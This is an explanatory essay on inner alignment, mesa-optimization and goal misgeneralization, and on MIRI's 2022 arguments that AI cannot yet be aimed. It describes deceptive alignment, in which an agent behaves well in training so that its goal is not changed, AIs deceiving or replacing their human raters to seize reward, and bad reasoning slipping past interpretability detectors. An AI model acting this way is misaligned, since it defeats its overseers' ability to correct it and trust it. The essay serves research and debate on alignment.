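# Inner alignment and the claim that AI cannot be aimed in MIRI's 2022 arguments

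## What did "inner alignment" and "mesa-optimization" mean before 2022?

AI alignment is the study of how to get AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. In June 2022, two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, published essays arguing that nobody knew how to do this for a highly capable system. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", and Nate Soares wrote "A central AI alignment problem: capabilities generalization, and the sharp left turn". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. Part of Yudkowsky's case used the term "inner alignment", which was three years old and already had two meanings.

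*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the terms "inner alignment" and "mesa-optimization", along with a glossary of related terms. Its definitions are strict, and much of the later disagreement comes from people using the words more loosely.

### What training selects

A modern AI system's behaviour comes from training rather than from code that programmers write line by line. Programmers set up a neural network, a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters, and choose a loss function, which scores the network's outputs on training examples. A training algorithm, usually some form of gradient descent, then adjusts the parameters in small steps, each in a direction that improves the score. In reinforcement learning, the network (usually called an agent) acts in an environment,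 and a reward takes the place of the loss function.

The score depends on the network's outputs and gives almost no information about how the network produces them, so two networks with quite different internal workings can score equally well. Hubinger and colleagues therefore distinguish what a system is optimized to do from what it optimizes for, if it optimizes for anything. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a designer searched through possible objects for one that would, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. Image classifiers are generally like the cap, in that training has optimized them for low error but they perform no optimization themselves.

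"Risks from Learned Optimization" uses "optimizer" to mean a system that internally searches a space of possibilities, such as outputs, plans or policies (rules for choosing actions), for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within the system. Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on the algorithm it runs and can't be determined from its behaviour alone. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches over parameters. A planning program that predicts the results of several plans and picks the best is also an optimizer.

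A neural network could run such a planning program even if no programmer put it there. There would then be two optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimizer and the trained network the mesa-optimizer, from a Greek prefix that they use as the opposite of "meta". The mesa-optimizer is the network itself, when the algorithm it has learned is a search, and they warn against picturing it as a small agent that emerges inside the network.

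Why would training produce one? The authors' main argument turns on the variety of the situations a system must handle, and they give it a toy model. Suppose an environment has N kinds of situation, each needing its own policy. Training has a budget of P bits of optimization, where one bit halves the set of remaining candidates. The trained system can do x bits of search of its own whenever it meets a situation, and producing a system able to do that costs training f(x) bits. Training spreads whatever remains across all N situations, so the total optimization that reaches any one of them is

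(P − f(x)) / N + x.

One more bit of internal search uses f′(x) bits of training, which could otherwise have provided f′(x)/N bits of tuning for each situation. The extra search therefore improves performance as long as f′(x) is smaller than N, so training should favour more internal search in more varied environments. *Risks from Learned Optimization* acknowledges that the model rests on questionable simplifications. For instance, the model ignores whether gradient descent can reach a search algorithm by small steps that each improve the score, a difficulty the paper discusses separately. The paper takes the view that the systems of 2019 produced no dangerous mesa-optimizers, and leaves open whether later ones would.

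### Three objectives and two alignment problems

Each of the two optimizers has its own objective. The base objective is the criterion that training uses to choose between networks, which is the loss function or the reward. The mesa-objective is the criterion that the mesa-optimizer uses to choose between its possible outputs. Developers write down only the base objective, and the mesa-objective is whatever objective training happened to find that gave good results.

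The paper distinguishes both from a behavioral objective, which is what a system appears to pursue, judging only by its actions. Formally, it is the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring the reward that would explain a system's behavior, would recover. Every system has a behavioral objective in this sense, even a bottle cap, whose objective is to behave like a bottle cap. The notion is informative only when the behavior is coherent enough for a short description of a goal to predict it.

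The paper defines outer alignment as the problem of closing the gap between the base objective and what the programmers intend, and inner alignment as the problem of closing the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. For example, a developer who rewards a cleaning robot for hiding dirt under the carpet has an outer alignment problem. If the reward is exactly right but the robot searches for plans that score well on some other measure, the problem is one of inner alignment.

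Hubinger and colleagues put the source of the inner problem into two lines:

θ* = the parameters θ that maximize E[O_base(π_θ)]

π_θ = the policy π that maximizes E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here E is the expected value, and π_θ is the policy that a network with parameters θ follows. Training selects the parameters by how well the policy scores on the base objective, O_base. The network computes that policy from its mesa-objective, O_mesa. The mesa-objective affects the first line only through the policy, so training can shape it only indirectly, and any mesa-objective that leads to the right behaviour on the training examples is good enough.

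### Red doors and blue doors

The paper illustrates this with a maze. Developers train an agent to find doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. The base objective gives 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. An alternative objective gives the same scores for reaching something red. The two objectives agree everywhere on the training mazes, so further training on those mazes could not distinguish between them.

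Now the developers put the agent into mazes where the doors are blue and some red objects are not doors. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the situations met in training and those met later. If the agent reliably goes to the blue doors, its objective agreed with the base objective all along, and "Risks from Learned Optimization" calls it robustly aligned. If it reliably goes to the red objects instead, the paper calls it pseudo-aligned, meaning that its mesa-objective agrees with the base objective on past training data but not across the situations it could meet later. The agent might also fail to navigate the new mazes at all, which the paper mentions only in a footnote.

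The red-seeking agent is still just as good at navigating mazes. Hubinger and colleagues describe the danger as a system whose "capabilities might generalize while its objective does not", an idea that reappears in the 2022 essays. An agent that gets lost in a new maze does little harm, but one that navigates well towards the wrong thing can do as much harm as its skill allows.

The red-door example is simple because the training mazes lack the information that would distinguish the two objectives. Another of the paper's examples shows that adding this information may not be enough. Pressing a button turns on a lamp after ten seconds, and the reward depends on the lamp. A careful observer could infer this from the delay. But an agent that maximizes button presses and an agent that maximizes lamplight will both press the button as often as they can, and training selects on their behavior.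 In other cases, an agent behaves well because of a mistaken belief. A robot whose objective is to minimize the amount of stuff in existence may clean a room very well while it believes that the dirt it removes is destroyed, then stop when its understanding of physics improves.

The most serious case in the paper is deceptive alignment, in which a mesa-optimizer models the training process and scores well on the base objective only to keep training from changing its own objective. In the paper's example, an agent whose objective is to reach corner B goes through five rounds, the first two of which are training. Going to corner A in both training rounds lets it reach B in the other three, whereas if it goes to B at once, training changes its objective and it reaches B only once. For deceptive alignment to occur, the agent must have an objective that extends beyond the next parameter update,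 have some model of what training selects for, and expect the threat of modification to end.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" suggests that developers might avoid the inner alignment problem by preventing mesa-optimizers from arising. They could train systems on narrow tasks, penalize long computations, or build a search procedure into the system by hand so that the network is less likely to learn its own. Each method has drawbacks. A penalty on computation, for example, could also favour crude proxy objectives in any mesa-optimizers that do arise, since using a proxy takes less computation than using the full base objective. If prevention worked, it might also ease the outer alignment problem, because a system that does not search may never push a slightly wrong objective to an extreme. Preventing mesa-optimizers eliminates the inner alignment problem only under the narrow definition,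 which limits the problem to mesa-optimizers.

### Optimization daemons

The underlying worry was older than the paper, and much of its history involves MIRI. In *Optimization daemons*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, Yudkowsky described how a system under heavy optimization pressure can itself become an optimizer, which he called a daemon of the process that produced it. On this account, humans are daemons of natural selection. An AI might likewise optimize one of its internal parts so hard that a daemon emerged and took over, with the goal of maximizing something that had once correlated with available memory. LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* dates the article to "probably" 2016 and notes that Wei Dai had raised a similar idea earlier on the SL4 mailing list.

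The Arbital article already lists safeguards similar to those in the 2019 paper. Developers can keep the optimization pressure too weak to create daemons, or restrict the solution space so that it contains none. Otherwise, the AI must understand the problem well enough to avoid creating daemons, or must create only subordinate reasoners that share all its goals and safety properties.

Hubinger and colleagues hoped to replace this framework, which they considered potentially misleading. The word "daemon" had come out of discussions about humans and evolution, and they thought it carried anthropomorphic connotations. They also insisted that a mesa-optimizer is not a subagent, which fits the same aim, since they wanted readers to stop picturing a daemon seizing control of its host. They kept evolution only as an analogy, and said they did not expect the analogy to withstand close scrutiny.

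MIRI supported this research. In *New paper* (2019), a blog post announcing the work, MIRI wrote that the distinction between the objective a system is selected for and the one it pursues "isn't new", and credited Yudkowsky's idea of daemons and an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The research added an exact vocabulary and a long analysis of when to expect a mismatch.

### From mesa-optimizers to misgeneralized goals

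Objections to the exactness of the 2019 definition began almost at once. In *Selection vs Control*, a post responding to the 2019 work, Abram Demski argued that "optimizer" covers two clusters of things. Selection compares many candidates and keeps the best, while control steers events as they unfold, as a thermostat does. The 2019 definition includes only selection, which Demski thought was not obviously right.

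Barnett (2019), in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, supported this point with two examples. Barnett argued that humans, the field's favourite example of a mesa-optimizer, fail the definition because most of their optimizing is implicit, with no explicit objective function. The second example was a small neural network trained in a maze that contains chests and keys, where the reward comes from opening chests. Such a network can learn to head for the nearest key by a simple rule of thumb, without any search, and it will still go after keys when they are no longer useful.

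Barnett preferred the term "malign generalization", taken from Hjalmar Wijk, for cases where a system trained on one objective does something else in deployment that is worse than failing completely. The choice of term mattered in practice because someone who thinks of the problem as misaligned search may plan to look inside a network, find its objective and check it. That plan fails if the network has no explicit objective.

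In the discussion under the post, one co-author of the 2019 paper replied that it had combined two claims, that trained agents are well described as optimizers and that an agent's own goals generally differ from the reward. The co-author was happy to give up the first claim and thought the second was the important one, but did not want to fall back on malign generalization, which makes no reference to goals. The co-author thought a solution would probably need some theory of how agents are built. Another commenter distinguished three levels of generality: bad generalization of any kind, bad generalization by a system that it makes sense to call goal-directed, and a system with an explicit search algorithm, world model and utility function. That commenter feared that the 2019 paper had left readers worrying about explicit search, when they ought to test their proposals against goal-directed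 systems in general.

There was also a good reply to the example of people. A system need not search all the time for the 2019 analysis to apply, so long as explicit optimization for the wrong objective produces some appreciable part of its behaviour. Similarly, for a prison guard's purposes, a prisoner who spends an hour a day planning an escape is much more like one who plans all day than one who never does. Humans therefore still work as an example, at least in their more deliberate moments, but the key-chasing network still doesn't meet the definition.

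Hubinger kept the narrow meaning. *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (Hubinger, 2020) calls the general problem objective robustness, which means that the goal apparent in a system's behaviour stays aligned with the base objective. Capability robustness means that the system continues to pursue that apparent goal well in new situations. Inner alignment applies only to mesa-optimizers. It is one way to achieve objective robustness, because a mesa-optimizer with the right mesa-objective will also behave as though it had the right objective. A network that performs no search can still be objective robust without being inner aligned. When asked, in effect, whether inner alignment could also mean the failure in which "your capabilities generalize but your objective does not", Hubinger answered that the term should refer only to the gap between base objective and mesa-objective.

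Hubinger explained the reason for this strictness in an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI risk research. He described a maze with a green arrow at its exit. An agent that has learned to reach the exit and one that has learned to reach the arrow behave identically in training, so behaviour cannot show which of them training will produce. That depends on the training method's inductive biases, which are its tendencies to arrive at one solution rather than another when both fit the data. These biases act on a network's internals, for example by favouring simple algorithms. Hubinger argued that estimating how likely a dangerous system is therefore requires describing its internals. This is a sound reason for studying mesa-optimizers, but a weaker one for reserving for them a phrase that others needed for the general problem.

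The general problem soon got a name that does not refer to an optimizer. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, first called it "objective robustness failure" and later adopted "goal misgeneralization", a term Rohin Shah had proposed. They define it as occurring when an agent earns low reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward. They add that this can happen without mesa-optimization and that their experiments do not demonstrate any.

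"Appears to optimize" needs a stricter test, because otherwise any failure would count as success at an odd goal, as with the bottle cap. Langosco and colleagues therefore compare two explanations of the agent's behaviour, one that it is pursuing some reward function and the other that it is merely executing a fixed policy. They call the goal misgeneralized only if the first explanation fits better and the reward is still low. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, so choosing between the explanations outside small test worlds is a matter of judgement.

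*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), which appeared four months after the MIRI essays, extended the idea from reinforcement learning to any learning system. Its definition also requires that the system could have achieved the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that a little further tuning would get it to do so. The definition doesn't require the system to represent a goal internally or to have a "desire" to pursue one. In one hypothetical case, an assistant learns before the COVID-19 pandemic to book Alice's meetings with friends in restaurants, as she prefers at the time. During the pandemic it keeps pressing for restaurants, although it knows that Alice would prefer a video call.

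Shah and colleagues call mesa-optimization a type of goal misgeneralization, while Langosco and colleagues treat the two as distinct phenomena, either of which can occur without the other. The second view fits the 2019 paper's definitions better, because a mesa-optimizer can be robustly aligned, in which case no goal has misgeneralized. Shah and colleagues explicitly use "inner misalignment" as another name for goal misgeneralization.

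### The two senses side by side

By the spring of 2022, much of the field had come to use "inner alignment" in a wider sense than the narrow one Hubinger defended.

| | Narrow sense | Wide sense |
|---|---|---|
| What has to match the training objective | The mesa-objective, which the system uses in its own search | The goal that the system's behaviour serves in new situations |
| Systems it applies to | Mesa-optimizers only | Any trained system |
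| Evidence of a failure | A search process inside the model, with the wrong objective | Competent behaviour directed at the wrong goal |
| An agent that seeks red objects instead of doors | A failure only if the agent searches over options and scores them by an explicit objective | A failure whatever happens inside the agent |
| Other names for the failure | Misaligned mesa-optimization | Objective robustness failure, goal misgeneralization |

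Both senses remained in use. In April 2022, Astral Codex Ten's *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers*, a popular blog post, set out to explain a joke about mesa-optimizers that Yudkowsky had passed on the week before, using the 2019 paper as its main source. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) named two general routes to misaligned agency. One was a badly specified goal, which it also calls an "outer alignment" failure. The other was goal misgeneralization, which took the place of inner alignment failure in the older pairing and does not require a mesa-optimizer.

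The evidence needed to refute a claim of inner misalignment depends on which sense is meant. Proof that a trained network performs no internal search would rule out inner misalignment in the narrow sense, and would mean that the strategy of preventing mesa-optimizers had succeeded. It would not rule out inner misalignment in the wide sense, because a network that relies on rules of thumb can still competently pursue the wrong goal.

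## What exactly did the 2022 texts say developers cannot do?

Yudkowsky posted "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" on the forum LessWrong on June 5, 2022. It has a preamble and 43 numbered items. He called it a "poorly organized list of individual rants", which he published because several attempts to organize it better had failed. In its three parts, he argues that the alignment problem is unavoidable and allows no fatal mistakes, sets out the technical difficulties, and criticizes the state of the field. He wrote *AGI Ruin* for readers who already accepted orthogonality, the claim that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, and instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same means, such as staying switched on and gaining resources.

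Soares's essay, from the same month, is much shorter and focuses on one difficulty, that an AI's capabilities generalize further than its alignment. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a later review of the debate, says the essay elaborates on a point already in Yudkowsky's list. Soares took the essay from a longer draft with help from Rob Bensinger, a colleague at MIRI, and hoped it would lead new researchers to work on what he considered the central problems.

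### The claim

Soares thought the technical problem of how to aim an AGI at all was harder than the moral problem of where to aim it. He named two problems that follow from the failure of alignment to generalize. One is directing a capable AGI towards an objective its developers have chosen. The other is making it corrigible, meaning that it has little unintended impact, acts cautiously and lets its operators correct it or shut it down. MIRI had proposed corrigibility as a research goal in 2014. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* describes the idea as building AIs that reliably cooperate with their programmers even though the AIs' goals are not yet quite right.

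Yudkowsky made a similar claim in his list, writing that there was no known way to use loss functions, sensory inputs or rewards to make a system's goals point at particular things in the world. He allowed that a goal might come to point at something in the world by accident, as human goals partly do, but on his view developers cannot control the result.

Yudkowsky reported that MIRI had tried to formalize corrigibility and failed. It had looked for a coherent formula for an agent that would let its operators shut it down without itself trying to bring the shutdown about. A failed search is better evidence that developers cannot do this than the mere absence of a method. But the search was for a formula describing an idealized agent, so its failure doesn't show that training could never produce a system that accepts shutdown in practice.

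Neither author denied that developers can get weaker systems to behave as they wish. Soares imagined a company called OpenMind that trains an AI in many games and simulations. The AI learns to pursue objectives that the operators describe in English, to let certain characters remove it from a game, and to answer moral questions correctly. The staff conclude that alignment was easy. Even granting this success, Soares expected the alignment to fail once the AI's capabilities extended far beyond its training.

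Another reason Yudkowsky set weak systems aside is that someone else would soon build a stronger one. His argument concerns systems that could carry out a "pivotal act", a single large task that prevents anyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world. His usual example was burning all GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI. He used it to show roughly how powerful such a system must be, and said he would not recommend doing it.

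Both authors claim that developers know of no method that would make an AI this powerful pursue an objective of their choice, or accept correction, in situations very different from its training. This claim about what people know is weaker than a prediction that every attempt will fail, because a developer could succeed without understanding why. Both authors also made that prediction, but it required a further argument about why capabilities should generalize when goals do not. In a follow-up post on other researchers' plans, Soares conceded to an imaginary critic that the problem might be easy, but answered that it still would not get solved unless people tried. That is a fair reply to someone who proposes to do nothing, but it gives no reason to think that the problem is hard.

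### Strawberries and diamonds

Yudkowsky and Soares both used simple tasks to show what they meant. The strawberry task, which Soares credits to Yudkowsky, is to get an AI to place two strawberries on a plate, identical down to the level of cells but not molecules, and then do nothing else. Copying a strawberry cell by cell is far beyond present technology, so the AI must be very capable. If it copies the strawberry instead of doing something else with its abilities, its developers have shown that they can direct it. If it then stops, they have probably made it corrigible, though Soares noted that it might instead have an extremely good grasp of what people mean by doing nothing.

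The task of putting two strawberries on a plate is deliberately unrelated to ethics. Everyone agrees on what the result would look like, so confusion about human values could not explain a failure. *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, by the AI researcher Quintin Pope, disputes that this task is especially hard in principle.

Other critics thought the strawberry task was a bad test because it might be harder than the alignment people actually need. An AI that cared about human life would fail the task because it would have a reason to keep acting after the second strawberry, to help people who were dying. The critics also doubted that training would ever naturally produce a mind with only one very limited goal. Defenders replied that the task resembles what they would want from a first AGI. This fits the advice of Soares, who recommended giving the first AGIs simple,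 limited goals that would end the period of acute risk, and leaving larger decisions to a later and more careful process. Doing nothing else afterward is part of the job for someone who expects to use AGI that way, but an odd requirement for someone who expects the first AGIs to be general assistants that look after people's interests.

The diamond task drops that requirement. The AI only has to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Soares brought it up in the follow-up post in response to a proposal to train AGIs to be truthful, so that people could ask them whether they were plotting anything. He asked how developers would get truthfulness into the system and keep it there as its capabilities grew. He argued that diamonds should be easier because the AI need not be corrigible and diamond is a simple physical structure, whereas a definition of truthfulness has to deal with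 what the operators believe and what counts as misleading them. But he thought researchers had "basically no idea how to do this". They could train an AI to make diamond-like things in many environments, but he expected it to do something else once it became capable enough.

Nobody proposes to build an AI that fills the universe with diamond, which would be fatal if it worked. The task is useful because it isolates the problem of aiming an AI at a chosen goal. The AI is assumed to be capable and need not be corrigible, and the goal is easy to state. An AI that steadily filled the universe with some other structure would fail.

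The example came from *Diamond maximizer*, in which Yudkowsky (2015) asked for a program that would make as much diamond as possible if it ran on an impossibly large computer. He defined diamond by counting carbon atoms that have covalent bonds to exactly four other carbon atoms. Because the goal was precise and computing power was plentiful, neither the complexity of human values nor the limits of hardware could explain why the problem was still unsolved. One remaining difficulty was that the program had to work whatever the laws of physics turned out to be, so it would have to identify what its designers called carbon atoms in a model of the world that the designers could not foresee. Yudkowsky called this problem ontology identification.

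In 2015 the problem was to write down a program, while in 2022 it was to train a system whose goal would survive a large gain in capability. Solving the first problem might do little to help a company training a neural network, and the company might solve the second without ever having a formula.

Soares's argument also depends on diamonds being an easier goal to instil than truthfulness, so that failure with diamonds implies failure with truthfulness. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, commented under the 2015 article that he doubted the diamond problem was much easier than the one people care about. Some critics of the 2022 essays went further and suggested that a goal such as plenty of dogs in the future might be easier to instil than diamonds, because minds that care about dogs already exist. If they are right, a goal that is simple to define may still be hard to train, and failure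 with diamonds would be weaker evidence about the goals developers want.

### What the authors did not claim

Yudkowsky wrote that none of his points concerned anything impossible in principle. He thought people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing all the simple ideas that work. He compared this to the history of neural networks. For decades, most networks passed signals through the sigmoid, a fairly complicated function that works badly in networks with many layers. Researchers later switched to the ReLU, which is just max(x, 0) and works much better. He suspected that alignment also had simple, robust solutions that nobody had found.

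He attributed practically all of the danger to the lack of retries. Researchers can experiment as much as they like on systems too weak to kill them, but they also have to succeed on what he called the "first critical try", the first time they operate a system that would kill everyone if it were misaligned. He would not have called any of the difficulties on his list impossible for ordinary science if researchers had a hundred years and unlimited attempts.

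Yudkowsky set a low standard for success. He would accept a powerful AGI that carried out a pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and wrote that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment". Soares adopted the same threshold and thought it silly to seek provable guarantees, so the objection that they demanded perfection is mistaken.

The low standard makes a large difference only if outcomes can fall between success and extinction, and Yudkowsky thought they mostly would not. He thought nearly all the difficulty lay in getting from certain death to any real chance of survival, and he expected that slightly more effort would then bring the risk below 5%. Someone who thinks misalignment comes in degrees could accept all his technical points about imperfect aim and still expect a roughly aimed system to meet his standard.

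Soares was the more hopeful of the two about the science. Many people believed he was pessimistic because the technical problem was extraordinarily difficult, but he called this "flatly false". He saw it as a normal problem of mastering a scientific field. He thought intelligence might be more complicated than physics, but that people have some introspective access to a working mind, which they don't have to subatomic particles. He agreed that having to master the subject before working much with real AGIs made it harder, but said that this alone would not have destroyed his hope. He was pessimistic because the problem was neglected, and he summed up his forecast as "death by problem not assailed". In the follow-up, he went through more than ten research plans and judged that most would not solve the central problem even if they succeeded on their own terms. He made exceptions for some approaches,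 including ambitious work on interpretability (the study of what happens inside trained networks) and the theoretical research of a few people whom MIRI supported. He expected that theoretical research to take a century at the pace of the previous decade, though he thought fifty people might do much better than the handful then involved.

Yudkowsky expected less from extra effort. He thought the field as it existed could not solve the problems, and that a billion dollars would mostly produce noise because neither funders nor researchers could tell good work from bad. Both denied that alignment was impossible, but only Soares gave much reason to think that recruiting more people would help.

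Soares also said in advance that he expected language models to become as good at moral questions as at other questions, and that he considered this weak evidence about whether alignment was easy. He wrote that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and that seeing AI pass certain thresholds of capability without a sharp left turn might too, though he could not specify the thresholds. He admitted that this was inconvenient, since people who doubted him might reasonably go on doubting until it was too late. It also makes the claim harder to test, because a system's success counts against it only if the system is capable enough.

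### Aiming an AI and choosing its goal

Later writers named the two problems Soares had distinguished. Aimability is the problem of getting an AI to do what its developers intend, whether the intention is good or bad. Goalcraft is the problem of deciding which goals would lead to the best outcomes. They proposed these terms because some people used "alignment" for the first problem and others used it for both. The 2022 claim is mainly about aimability, so an AI that faithfully served a dictator would refute it just as much as one that served everybody.

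The two problems are not fully separate, because some targets are harder to hit than others. Yudkowsky described two approaches to alignment. In one, developers build an AI that wants exactly what humanity would want after more knowledge and reflection, an idea known as coherent extrapolated volition, and then let it act without supervision. In the other, they build a corrigible AI, which doesn't share all of humanity's values but still accepts correction. He considered the first far too complicated for a first try, and the second less hopeless but still unworkable. Soares regarded even the choice of goal as largely technical. In his view, developers would specify a process for finding out what people value rather than define goodness by hand, and he thought this too difficult a goal to give to the first AGI.

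MIRI has not always kept the distinction in its wording. In a later revision of the list's preamble, it refers to deep technical obstacles to "aiming smarter-than-human AGIs at the right goals", which covers both problems. The revision keeps Yudkowsky's low standard for success and his statement that nothing is impossible in principle.

Aimability and goalcraft differ from inner and outer alignment. Outer alignment in the 2019 sense leaves open whether the developers intend something good. The developer of the dirt-hiding robot, for example, had a good goal, a clean room, but failed to aim the robot at it. Some readers thought the terms were just new names for inner and outer alignment, which is understandable because a popular definition of inner alignment, how to aim an AI robustly at any objective at all, is very close to Soares's phrase. Other participants pointed out the difference,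 and one reader who had equated the two pairs withdrew the comparison.

Aiming an AI system therefore includes both inner and outer alignment, at least when developers train the system on an explicit objective. So the claim that nobody can aim an AGI is broader than the claim that nobody has solved inner alignment.

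## What work does inner-alignment language do in the list of lethalities?

Yudkowsky's argument that developers cannot choose an AI's goal rests mainly on items 16 to 19 of his list. On MIRI's website, these items open the section titled "Central difficulties of outer and inner alignment". Items 16 and 17 are about inner alignment, item 18 is about outer alignment, and item 19 doesn't fit either category well. None of the four requires a mesa-optimizer in the 2019 sense, which is a network that runs its own search.

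Items 16 to 19 of the list explain why Yudkowsky thinks we would not get an aligned AGI by training a very large network on examples of agents doing nice things and mentioning corrigibility somewhere. He attributes this plan to an imagined optimist, whom he imitates at the start of the list's technical part. The optimist thinks of machine learning as a genie that grants wishes to anyone with enough computing power, and of a loss function as more or less a wish in English.

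### Items 16 and 17: what training puts inside a system

In item 16, Yudkowsky claims that even very thorough training on an exact loss function does not make an AI represent that loss internally and keep pursuing it in new situations. His first premise is that natural selection optimized humans for inclusive genetic fitness (success in passing on genes, including through relatives), yet humans don't explicitly pursue it. Second, he thinks the first solutions that score fairly well in a real training process, which has limited resources, will not have the loss as their inner goal. He says there are deep theoretical reasons to expect this but doesn't develop them in the item. His fairly narrow conclusion rules out proposals which assume that training on a loss built from a simple concept will produce perfect inner alignment with that concept.

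This is an inner alignment problem, and the phrase "explicit internal representation" recalls the definition of an optimizer in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). The paper's example of such a network is TreeQN, which plans by searching a tree of possible futures, though its designers built in that search. Yudkowsky's claim does not depend on the network being like TreeQN. A network that works by rules of thumb has no explicit objective, so it has no explicit representation of the loss. For the claim to matter, the network only has to be good at pursuing something other than what the developers trained it on.

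*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a LessWrong post from April 2026, reviews the list item by item in light of current models. The reviewer accepted item 16 and added that modern language models don't seem to be learning any loss function. The reviewer concluded that any argument that also assumes AIs are simple optimizers needs a separate reason why training would tend to produce one.

Yudkowsky makes a more general claim in item 17. He says that developers have no systematic method for giving a system a particular inner property or verifying that it has one, though they may sometimes succeed in producing the one they want. He argues that a loss function can only score what is observable from outside, and systems with different inner workings can behave in the same way. For example, a system that behaves well in order to fool its developers looks just like one that behaves well for the reasons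 they hoped. He concludes that good behaviour in training is a poor guide to what the system will do elsewhere.

Hubinger and colleagues had made a similar point about mesa-objectives in 2019. Item 17 extends it to every inner property, including honesty or a willingness to be shut down, and to networks that do not perform search. It therefore describes an inner alignment problem only in the wide sense of the term. In Yudkowsky's example, a system deliberately fools its developers. To do this, it must understand something about its training and plan around it, much like the deceptively aligned mesa-optimizer of the 2019 paper. His claim does not require such planning, because the red-seeking maze agent's behaviour in training was just as misleading without any such plan.

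Interpretability research tries to provide the missing verification, but Yudkowsky argued later in the list that this would not be enough. Developers could find out that a moderately capable system is planning to kill people without learning how to build a more capable one that isn't. Training a system against a detector of bad thoughts selects partly for better thoughts and partly for bad thoughts that the detector misses.

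One commenter under the original post went further, citing Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given non-trivial behavioural property. The commenter also pointed out that one could get around this by looking for a mechanism inside the network that guarantees the behaviour. The theorem is also about arbitrary programs, so it does not show that any particular network is hard to check. Item 17 is more convincing as a report that nobody has a reliable method than as an argument that none could exist.

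### Items 18 and 19: reward, sense data and the world

In item 18, Yudkowsky supposes that inner alignment has gone perfectly and the AI cares about exactly the reward signal. He claims this would still be fatal, because no signal available in training reliably shows whether an action was aligned. When people score an AI's actions, the AI can get a high score by doing what they want, but also by deceiving them, corrupting them, or replacing them with something else that sends high scores. He thinks an AGI that optimized the signal strongly enough would take control of it and kill the people who might interfere.

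This is an outer alignment problem, like the cleaning robot that earns reward by hiding dirt. Item 18 adds that a capable AI can also interfere with the people doing the scoring. Yudkowsky assumes an AI that pursues reward strongly and competently. A mesa-optimizer with reward as its objective would qualify, but so would any other system good enough at finding ways to get reward.

In item 19, Yudkowsky claims that no known method makes an AI's goals point at particular things in the world. He argues that, on paper, present methods can at best align an AI with direct functions of its sense data and reward, and that any given sense data could come from a world that is deadly to people. He uses the example of a webcam: nobody knows a rule about its images that, if satisfied, would guarantee the safety of the people outside its view. If developers wanted an AI to make diamonds and rewarded it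 for images of diamonds, a photograph in front of the lens would earn the same reward. Yudkowsky regards this as a fact about the environment, so it holds whatever kind of optimizer the AI is.

The webcam argument is about outer alignment, because it concerns what a training signal can express. But item 19's main claim is about something inside the AI, which would have to refer to diamonds rather than to images of them. Developers don't write that part of the AI, so even with a good way to describe diamonds, they would still have to get the AI to care about diamonds. Item 19 therefore covers parts of both outer and inner alignment. Its wording comes closest of the four to assuming a mesa-optimizer, since Yudkowsky refers to whatever goal "accidentally ends up being inner-optimized over". But the argument doesn't depend on one, because an agent that works by rules of thumb can also reliably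 go after images of diamonds instead of diamonds.

### How the four items combine

Item 16 alone doesn't show that developers cannot choose an AI's goal. It shows only that they shouldn't expect the goal to be the loss function. They might still know which other goal a given loss would produce, and pick the loss accordingly. The stronger conclusion requires all four items, roughly as follows:

1. With present methods, developers influence an AI's goal through data, losses and rewards.
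2. The AI ends up pursuing either the training signal itself or something else.
3. If it pursues the signal, and is capable enough, it will take control of the signal instead of doing what the developers wanted (item 18).
4. If it pursues something else, as item 16 suggests, the developers have no general way to choose what that is or to check it (item 17).
5. In particular, they have no known way to make the goal refer to a chosen thing in the world, such as diamonds (item 19).
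6. So no known method gives a powerful AI a goal that its developers chose and would want it to have.

The conclusion needs its last few words. If training reliably produced AIs that pursued reward, developers would in a sense know how to aim an AI, though only at a target that Yudkowsky thinks would kill them. Item 19 excludes this case, because a method that could aim an AI only at reward or sense data would still fail the diamond task.

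The argument depends most on item 17. If developers could reliably choose and check what goes on inside an AI, it would not matter that training on a loss fails to instil that loss, or that pursuing reward would be deadly, because they could give the AI some other goal. They could also make the goal refer to diamonds, so item 19 would no longer hold. Item 17 also depends least on any theory of optimizers, so the argument can hold even if it is quite doubtful that trained networks contain them.

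### Why good behaviour in training is not enough

This would matter less if developers could train and test an AI in the same conditions in which they later used it. They could then correct its behaviour whenever it went wrong, whatever was happening inside it. In items 10 to 15, Yudkowsky argues that they can't match the conditions, because training must be safe while the eventual use must be dangerous.

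Developers cannot let an AI take actions that might kill them, see whether it does, and adjust the loss. They have to train it in conditions where a misaligned system would do no great harm, then hope its alignment carries over to dangerous ones (item 10). Some tasks are also too expensive to train on directly. An AI cannot learn to build nanotechnology by failing a million times, so its abilities must carry over from tasks that are cheaper to train on, and its alignment must carry over with them (item 11). Greater intelligence also changes the conditions, because it gives the AI new options (item 12).

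Some alignment problems may not appear until an AI has those options. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that acts more aligned than it is to deceive its programmers. If this problem appears about as early as the typical one, around half of a superintelligence's alignment problems will first appear after it (item 13). Researchers could try to produce the later problems in the laboratory beforehand, but they would have to predict all the important ones, reproduce them in the right form, and find solutions that still worked later.

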